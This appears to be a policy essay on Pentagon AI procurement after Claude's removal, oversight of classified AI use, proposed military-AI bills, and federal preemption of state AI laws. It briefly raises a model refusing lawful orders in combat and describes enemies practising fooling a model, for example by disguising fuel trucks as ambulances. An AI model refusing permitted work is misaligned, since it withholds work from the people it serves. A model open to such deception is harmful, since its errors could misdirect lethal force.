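The deadline also moved. Breaking Defense obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that set a new 180-day limit. If the 180 days began on that date, the deadline moved from 2 to 29 September. The Pentagon may therefore have been on schedule when Emil Michael gave his estimate of 90% on 10 September, but only because it had given itself almost four extra weeks.

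Michael told Vincent that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) also reported his claim that the ability to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth. Sankar therefore had a business reason to make the change sound easy.

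#### Why the switch was possible

Installing a different model takes minutes, but reconnecting it to other software, getting security approval and retraining staff take longer, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Claude's limited role made it easier to remove. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent, and said it sat on top of existing software in certain parts of the classified networks and could not trigger a weapon. A future model that runs tasks across many systems could be much harder to replace because other software would depend on it, so the experience of 2026 may be a poor guide to how hard a switch would be in 2030.

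A model is also easier to replace than most military equipment. Trope recalls that the Army and the Air Force had trouble changing how they maintained the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others, because they lacked rights to the technical data. The original maker can keep the maintenance work for as long as an aircraft stays in service, which may be decades. The Pentagon can't retrain ChatGPT without OpenAI's help either, but it can switch to a rival model.

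The percentage of work moved doesn't measure the quality of that work. Kahn worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different ones a new model makes. Heavy users had the most to relearn because they had built their own workflows around Claude. To confirm there was no operational impact, the Pentagon would need to compare errors and working time before and after the switch.

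The president and the defence secretary had ordered this change of supplier, which probably helped speed up approvals. An office that wanted to switch only because it had found a cheaper model could not count on the same help.

Even so, the switch is strong evidence that the Pentagon was not locked in to one laboratory's model. Anthropic's early start kept rivals out for more than a year but gave the company little protection once the Pentagon wanted to leave.

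### Platforms, clouds and chips

The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven but kept the rest of the system, so it learned little about how hard it would be to replace Palantir or the cloud services and chips that the models need.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Public figures | Tested by Claude's removal? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | $5.5 million obligated to OpenAI | Yes | HigherGov |
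| Platforms | Palantir | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion | No | Toh and Ayoub |
| Clouds | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Contract worth up to $9 billion | No | Toh and Ayoub |
| Chips | NVIDIA | No separate figure | No | |

Palantir would probably be harder to replace than Anthropic was. Its Foundry software combines a customer's scattered data into a form that people and other programs can use, and its Gotham software helps officers choose targets and assign forces. A new supplier would first have to rebuild the connections to the customer's data. Every branch of the armed forces has bought software from Palantir, so many people would also need retraining.

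Some of the newer defence companies also depend on Palantir. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and Shield AI, which makes software for drones, both use its technology for key components, so Palantir benefits when either wins a contract. A partnership like Anthropic's with Palantir and Amazon lets a laboratory enter the government market sooner than it could alone, but it also gives the intermediary some control over who enters.

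The intermediary's position becomes stronger as models become easier to swap. Officers using Maven can choose another model from the menu if a laboratory raises its price, but they have no similar choice of platforms if Palantir raises its price. The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude may therefore have weakened the laboratories' bargaining power and strengthened Palantir's.

The cloud market is less worrying, because four companies share the Pentagon's main contract and one could in principle take over another's work. Moving large amounts of classified data would still take time, and nobody has shown how long. The chip market is the most worrying, because NVIDIA has most of it worldwide. According to Sankar, the Pentagon also uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models, so the company supplies both a model and the hardware that rival models need.

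### Reflection

The strongest sign that the Pentagon is open to newcomers is its choice of Reflection, a start-up that had not released a model. The Pentagon could run and adapt Reflection's open-source models without asking the company's permission. After its recent trouble with a sole supplier, the Pentagon has good reason to support such a company early.

Warren, a Democratic senator who opposes much of the Pentagon's AI policy, suspected there might be another reason. In July she asked Hegseth which criteria Reflection had met, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. Her questions don't establish that any such discussion took place, but published criteria would have made them easy to answer.

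If officials chose Reflection for its connections, the choice would still weaken the established laboratories, but it would hardly open the market. Other start-ups would not know how to qualify and would have reason to spend money on lobbyists instead of engineers. Officials would also gain more power over suppliers, since a company that owes its place to their favour is unlikely to refuse them anything.

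Reflection may also have ties to a larger firm. In her question about the award, Warren cites an article that describes an AI start-up backed by NVIDIA. If that start-up is Reflection, its success would also extend the reach of the dominant chip maker.

Warren also asked which companies had negotiated with the Pentagon without reaching an agreement. That list would be at least as useful as the criteria, because it would show whether the Pentagon had turned away newcomers with working models. The number of suppliers may also fall again. Michael told a conference in March that he wanted "ideally all options, and then maybe you narrow them over time", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. If Reflection is still on the networks after that, and officers choose its model over OpenAI's and Google's, that will show that a newcomer can compete there. If hardly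 anyone uses its model, the list of eight suppliers will have made the market look more competitive than it is.

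## Who can check what is done on classified networks?

The US military used AI to help choose targets for years before the public heard about it. Just Security reports that the military used the Maven system in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, and that this became public only in March 2026, in a journalist's book. Some members of Congress may have known much sooner, because committees can hear classified briefings.

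| Possible check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings, when the Pentagon delivers them | Testimony and documents, by subpoena |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records | Access to records, if necessary by suing; it can only recommend changes |
| Inspectors general | Nearly everything in their own agency | Documents from contractors, but no change in policy |
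| Courts | What the parties to a case bring them | Obedience to their orders |
| Freedom of Information requesters | What remains after redaction | Release of records, through a lawsuit |
| Suppliers | From almost nothing to the output of their safety software | Little, beyond ending the contract |
| Employees | Their own work | Nothing, but they can refuse or report |
| Independent evaluators | The versions that a company or agency lets them test | Nothing |

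Inspectors and committees can see the most, but neither can order the Pentagon to stop using a model in a particular way. A court can, but only after someone with the right to sue learns enough to bring a case.

### Congress

Congress passes a defence authorization act almost every year and uses it to demand information. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how three recent acts have built up its view of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must now:

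- brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09
- report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed
- notify the committees within 30 days when it waives the directive's reviews, giving its reasons in unclassified form

According to Lawfare, the latest of these acts, for fiscal year 2026, also gives Congress some visibility into the Pentagon's legal analysis of such weapons and requires each intelligence agency to track how safe and effective its AI is.

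Congress gets less information about general-purpose models. The 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to design a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing the department's major systems by January 2028. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so several generations could be released and replaced before the first assessment is due. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so the requirement would not cover a model that 40 officers used to plan air strikes.

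The same act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by the end of June, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

#### Senator Warren's letters

Warren wrote to Hegseth about military AI on 23 March 2026 and again on 6 July. In the second letter, she complained that earlier requests from Congress had produced no details of the contracts. So even if the Pentagon replied to the March letter, it did not disclose the terms.

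In her July letter, Warren asked ten questions, the first of which requested the full text of all eight agreements and of any changes proposed during negotiations. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified where practicable. It is unclear whether the Pentagon replied. If it sent her the contracts, they were still not public in September, when The Intercept was waiting for the classified-network agreements of OpenAI's competitors.

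A letter from one senator is only a request, which the Pentagon can ignore with little consequence. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that decision, and Warren's party was in the minority. Her questions were still useful because they were specific. For example, the Pentagon could answer yes or no when asked whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, and if it declines, anyone can see which question it left unanswered.

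Congress can also put pressure on individual officials. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). This gives an official a personal reason to finish a report.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can examine programmes that the public can't see, and it usually publishes what it finds. But it can't make the Pentagon act on those findings, for example by requiring it to track which prototypes lead to production contracts.

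An inspector general works inside an agency and can demand almost any of its records. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. These offices often classify their work on secret programmes, so they may have investigated frontier models without publishing a report.

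Outsiders who try to do some of this work themselves have found it harder since 2025. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, describes several obstacles:

- The government's main public spending website leaves out other transaction agreements.
- In early 2026 the government began redirecting users of another procurement database to a site that requires an account.
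- A security researcher managed to insert two false $1 payments to OpenAI into official records, to show that it could be done.
- The inspector general of the General Services Administration stopped answering Poulson's questions about the new site.

An unanswered email from a journalist is weak evidence about what an inspector is doing. The false payments are more worrying, since an auditor might rely on the same records. The Pentagon has also deliberately deleted the public entries for roughly $200 million of AI surveillance contracts. In January 2025 it cited national security exceptions in the purchasing rules as its legal justification, as Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*.

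### Courts

People under secret government surveillance usually struggle to sue. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Secrecy can therefore end a case before a judge considers whether the surveillance was lawful.

A supplier is in a better position, since it knows when the government has punished it. Anthropic's lawsuits ended in conflicting rulings, but they revealed facts that no official had volunteered, including the Pentagon's internal memorandum on the company and the finding that Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. This kind of disclosure depends on a dispute, because a supplier and the Pentagon have no reason to go to court if they get along, and their dealings then stay private.

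### The Intercept's lawsuit

Anyone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if the agency refuses. Agencies may withhold classified information and trade secrets, which together can cover most of an AI contract.

The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to Biddle, it obtained more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements with the four laboratories and on later amendments. The government blacked out many passages, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, concerned a classified network.

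The public still learned more about these deals from the lawsuit than from Warren's letters. A requester under the Act can ask a judge to enforce a deadline or examine a redaction, which a senator can't do by writing a letter. But the process was slow. By the time the articles appeared, the first agreements were about 14 months old and the laboratories had replaced the models those agreements covered.

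The most revealing passage, which sought "minimal refusal rates", may also have been released by accident. If it was only in a draft, as the Pentagon and OpenAI say, the public learned of it because officials sent the wrong file. Either way, the department couldn't readily say which version of the contract it had signed only months earlier, which would matter in an audit.

Agencies sometimes withhold nearly everything even when the work is unclassified. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that supplies generative AI to the military. It answered a request about the contract with pages that were completely blacked out, as shown in 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

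Even a complete contract would not show how anyone used the model. An investigator needs the system's logs or a witness to find that out.

### Suppliers, employees and evaluators

OpenAI's safety software may help it detect some misuse, while Anthropic depended on hearing about it from others. A supplier that notices misuse has to consider that complaining could lose it the contract and, since September 2026, could also lead to its exclusion.

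Pentagon staff and the laboratories' cleared engineers are most likely to see an abuse. Giving classified information to a journalist is a crime, so they can lawfully report it mainly to an inspector general or a congressional committee. According to MeriTalk, one of the military AI bills in the Senate would protect staff who report misuse of AI, safety concerns or violations of civil liberties, and would set up confidential and anonymous channels for them. Anonymity may be hard to keep on a network that records who opened which file. Since 2025, staff have mostly spoken up about matters other than abuse. Pentagon officials have told reporters about the quality of their tools, and employees of OpenAI and Google have supported Anthropic in court.

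Independent evaluators can test a model before or after its release, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. Their results may be of little use in judging a classified version that refuses fewer requests and has access to military data. Khlaaf, who wants independent assessments instead of the companies' own forecasts, told Biddle that letting laboratories judge such risks is a "subversion of democratic processes". But an independent assessor would need the Pentagon's permission to examine the classified version, and could probably publish only what the Pentagon approved.

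### What has to stay secret?

The first argument for secrecy is that it protects soldiers. If an enemy knows that a headquarters uses a certain model to sort its drone footage, the enemy can buy the public version and practise fooling it. Test results could be even more useful to an enemy. If an enemy learns that a model often mistakes fuel trucks for ambulances, it can paint its fuel trucks to encourage that mistake.

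Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as their prices and the design of their safety software, and may decline government work if they expect the government to publish them. An official may reasonably withhold a detail that is harmless on its own but would reveal something sensitive when combined with other facts.

These are good reasons to hide particular facts, but not to hide the rules. The Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09, so it evidently accepts that enemies may know in general terms how it controls autonomous weapons. OpenAI has published parts of its contract. Biddle found the same wording in all four of the 2025 agreements, which were signed by competing companies, so that wording is unlikely to be a trade secret.

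| Information | Danger in full publication | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Low | The clauses themselves, without prices |
| Test results | High, if they reveal a specific weakness | Whether a system passed, and error rates for broad types of task |
| Incidents | High, if they reveal methods or places | Yearly counts, by severity |
| Choice of suppliers | Low | The criteria, and the number of firms rejected |
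| Targets, prompts and safety settings | High | Nothing |

This kind of summary has precedents. US intelligence agencies publish yearly counts of the people they target under certain surveillance laws without naming them. Congress also judged that the Pentagon can explain a waiver of its autonomous weapons rules in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary.

Incident counts would need careful reading. An office that reports every small error will look worse than one that reports none, and regular audits would help with this problem. Ten errors in a million uses are also very different from ten in a hundred, so it would help to publish the number of uses as well.

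### Proposals for stronger checks

Most of the current proposals are in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 or in separate bills that senators introduced to influence it. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in a closed session on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The full Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July in favour of starting debate on it, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

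The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and is not yet law. Negotiators often drop or rewrite what a committee approved, so the AI rules in the June draft need checking against the final act.

#### Limits written into law

A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by replacing a company that objects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would go furthest. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets and ban most autonomous weapons, except for narrow purposes such as defending a base or ship against incoming missiles.

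Gillibrand's bill would also forbid using AI to identify Americans across datasets or map their habits. A Pentagon office that matched a city's phone records to its residents' names would break that rule whichever model it used. The bill makes an exception for counterintelligence, but only to deal with a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's people or property. Wanting to identify everyone who visits certain buildings would probably not qualify.

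The Senate committee instead based its draft on a bill from Coons and Reed. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), that bill would require human oversight and a manual override only until AI systems reach a certain level of reliability. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the draft does not adopt Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

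The main difficulty with statutory limits is that AI changes faster than Congress changes laws. A rule written for today's models could forbid a safer weapon in 2029 or fail to cover a more dangerous one. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them. That would keep the rules current, but a divided Congress might let them lapse. The House draft avoids some of the rigidity by giving the Pentagon a year to rewrite its own policy, which must include a way to identify the commander responsible for each use of force.

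#### Standard clauses

If every contract contained the same public terms, Congress and the public could read them without a lawsuit, and no company would have to bargain alone. Gillibrand's bill includes one such clause, which would require companies to report thefts of model weights, foreign infiltration and tampering with training data within 72 hours of discovering them, and dangerous flaws or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The Pentagon would have 90 days to add the clause to existing contracts.

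This would improve what Congress knows about the models, but it would reveal much less about the people who use them. The bill's list of incidents covers thieves, spies and misbehaving software, but not specifically officials who use a working model to break the law.

Standard terms can also make things worse. The any-lawful-use clause is a standard term, and Hegseth's order to include it everywhere removed the room to negotiate that Anthropic had used. Start-ups and cloud providers also need different terms on prices and intellectual property, as defenders of flexible contracts would point out, but there is less reason to vary a duty to report a stolen model.

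Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June. Separately, a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft includes it. The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for similar data. The programme and the repository would both collect numbers that officials could use to publish a yearly count.

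#### AI tools for Congress, courts and watchdogs

Pentagon staff already use AI to write some of the reports that Congress reads. A committee with a few dozen staff could use similar tools to compare those reports with earlier ones, find contradictions, and search thousands of pages of contracts. GAO could look for unusual patterns in a system's logs.

But a better model would not help Congress review files that the Pentagon refuses to hand over. Warren, for example, did not have the eight contracts. A second classified system would also give foreign spies another target, and Congress would probably have to buy its models from the companies it is supposed to oversee.

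Congress can already buy commercial software, so it would mainly need money and secure computers for this rather than new legal powers. Congress would be wise not to depend on the executive branch for its purchases. When Trump turned against Anthropic, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI service the same day. Congress would have lost the model too if it had been using that service.

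#### Models that refuse plainly unlawful orders

A soldier must disobey an obviously illegal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Developers could train military models to refuse such orders too. This check would work immediately, even on a network that no outsider can see, whereas an inspector might arrive a year later.

A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would catch only the obvious ones, however, because whether a strike is lawful depends on facts that the model may not have. Poulson cites CNN's finding that the American strike on an elementary school in Iran was at least partly due to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the school as a military target. The database would have listed the school as a military target, so the model would have had no reason to object. An official could deliberately mislead a model in the same way.

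Commanders also worry about a model that refuses a lawful order in combat, and in a June memorandum Trump told agencies not to let a company block the use of systems that missions depend on. Congress could resolve that conflict with a statute, which would take precedence over the memorandum.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* includes a similar provision for weapons. A system would have to stop for a designated commander's review before it attacked a target outside its orders or acted against the law. That would help if the machine made a mistake, but not if the commander gave the unlawful order. Schiff's bill went to the same committee as Gillibrand's, and the committee's draft follows neither closely.

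#### Audits by cleared staff

Auditors with security clearances could use logs to check whether people had followed the rules, but only if the logs existed. Schiff's bill would require records of how a weapon system chose its targets and what its operators did, in enough detail for a later review. Gillibrand's bill would require similar records for the Pentagon's riskiest uses of AI.

Suppose auditors pick 1,000 sessions at random from a year's use of a model. If one session in 200 broke the rules, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing every violation. If only one in 100,000 did, that chance would be 99%. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread carelessness but will probably miss a rare, serious abuse. Auditors are more likely to find such abuse by following up complaints or searching for particular kinds of request.

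Secrecy limits what such auditors can achieve. They couldn't show the public their evidence, and the executive branch they would be auditing can deny or withdraw their security clearances. GAO's auditors would still be a better choice than a new office inside the Pentagon, because they answer to Congress.

The bills and laws so far mostly leave the checking to the Pentagon itself. Schiff's bill would open weapon systems to audit by the Pentagon's cleared personnel. The 2026 act, already law, provides for an assessment team, but its leader is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office signed the first contracts with the laboratories.

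## Does lobbying for federal over state rules concentrate power?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written most of the rules for the companies that sell frontier models to the federal government. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Some AI companies and investors want Congress to replace such laws with one national rule. Critics object that fifty states can now restrain an AI company, and that a national rule would leave that power only to the federal government, which is also the company's customer.

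### Floors and ceilings

Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter, can be partial. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops states from requiring more. If Congress required companies to report dangerous incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the same choice in the debate over a federal privacy law, where supporters of a ceiling emphasise the cost of following many state laws.

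Congress can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from regulating something but sets no federal rule in its place.

A federal bill's wording largely determines how many state laws it would displace. Courts have often presumed that Congress does not mean to override state law unless it clearly says so. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that this presumption no longer applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. A vague preemption clause could therefore displace more state laws than its sponsors expect.

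### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the main laws at stake. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which few companies can afford, and their heaviest duties fall on large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes what those developers must do:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide how to use models internally
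- publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York

SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. New York requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

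These are mainly duties to publish and report, and a company can meet them without revealing much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal researcher Bullock (2026) wrote that xAI had complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more under that law.

### From a moratorium to a possible floor

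The broadest attempt at preemption was a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI. Supporters offered to cut this to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) regards the vote as a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise authority will persist.

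That pressure returned within months. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to a news report reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies. President Trump supported the idea. Senator Ed Markey wrote to fellow Democrats asking them to oppose the whole bill (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2025). Republicans then dropped the provision, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to this bill, so the fact that they chose it is not evidence that the Pentagon wanted preemption.

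On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has opposed every federal attempt to do so since December 2025.

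The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Just Security, its main targets included state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety or could hold them liable for catastrophes.

#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set national rules for frontier models and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

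Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws. That seems wrong, since the companies would have had to follow the federal version instead.

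Bullock thinks the draft would have reached much further than those three laws. Courts tend to judge a state law by what it does rather than how its drafters describe it. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court treated a California ban on selling certain pork as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from giving. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might fail if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thinks the draft would also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

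More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so the opposition was bipartisan.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The preemption would have no end date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would also take effect at once, although the new federal audit system would need years to develop.

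Other bills might preempt state law less openly. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. I doubt a court would agree, because the bill covers voluntary practices, and judges normally find a field occupied only when federal rules are extensive.

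#### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the next morning they were on course for as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. They would also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes).

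On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks before the elections to pass their own bill. One possibility was a reported proposal from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but it seemed far from agreed.

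### Who paid for what

Most of the AI industry's election money came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit |
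| Fundraising it announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Fundraising in committee filings | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Election spending in filings | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

The figures from filings come from Citation Needed's trackers, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The networks' own totals come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Each network includes a nonprofit that may keep its donors secret, which probably explains much of the difference between the filings and the networks' totals. Public First's committees also reported spending more than they raised, so the tracker has probably missed some of their income.

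Four people gave about 93% of the money that Leading the Future's committees reported raising. They include Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Their gifts were personal, so OpenAI can truthfully say it didn't make them, but a politician who knows where Brockman works may not distinguish between his money and the company's.

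Anthropic gave its $20 million in February 2026, about two weeks before the government banned its products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) quoted the company as saying "we need good policy: flexible regulation". Despite that headline, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company stipulated that nobody may use its money on elections. The condition may not achieve much, because a group that receives $20 million for advocacy can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's staff gave the committees another $3.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei.

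Meta set up its own committees, which had spent $1.9 million by about mid-year, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

#### What the money achieved

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

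This was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the side that spent more than twice as much lost and the winner broadly agreed with that losing side on policy. Other politicians may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was about $5 million, for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, though Republicans did badly almost everywhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

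Money spent on safe seats can't change who wins, but it may help donors get a meeting with the winner. Election results are therefore a poor measure of influence. Comparing the text of later bills with what the donors asked for would be more useful.

#### What the companies said

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was "far too blunt an instrument". Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Both companies have said they would prefer a national standard, so they disagree mainly about how strict it should be and what states may do until it exists.

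Google and Meta can oppose state laws through their trade group, CCIA. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. The group also opposed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. These positions are consistent if CCIA aims to limit what any government can impose on its members.

Federal lobbying reports are of limited use because a company reports its total spending each quarter and lists the bills it lobbied on, but doesn't have to say which side it took or how much it spent on each bill. The American Innovators Network, a group that includes Andreessen Horowitz, did pay lobbyists specifically to promote preemption, but only $10,000 in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence.

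### Where the power would go

Only about three states have their own rules for frontier models, and those laws are very similar. The other states matter mainly because they could act later. Bullock considers the laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 more important than any the draft would have removed. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, so a ceiling that Congress set in 2026 might remain long after the models it was written for were obsolete.

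Who would gain power depends on the type of preemption. A moratorium gives power to the companies, because nobody replaces the rules that states can no longer make. A ceiling that a federal department administers gives much of it to the executive branch. A floor shifts very little power, since states can still set stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, which summarises legislation. Suppose a laboratory refused the Pentagon's terms and then released a new model. The defence secretary who wanted those terms and the commerce secretary who could suspend the model would both work for the same president, so the laboratory would have a reason to accommodate the Pentagon even if neither official mentioned a suspension.

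The bill would also exempt the auditors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills. Companies would share more with an auditor if they knew the public would not see the information, but then only the government and the company would know whether the government had ignored a warning about one of its own suppliers.

The June draft included one good protection against this. States would have lost the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards. This would have allowed an official independent of the president to take a favoured supplier to court.

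The executive could still regulate AI if preemption were blocked. In June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market, relying on laws that Congress had not written for AI and without giving the company a fair procedure. Bullock expects more improvised, case-by-case decisions like this if Congress does nothing. A statute that defines the danger and lets the company appeal could give a president less freedom to punish a supplier than he has now.

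### Three replies to the critics

#### A patchwork favours large firms

Legal costs burden small companies most. Suppose that complying with one state's AI law costs $200,000 a year and ten states have such laws. The $2 million total would be 10% of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million, but about 0.01% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported in October 2026. These costs are invented, and real ones would grow more slowly than the number of laws because states copy one another's laws.

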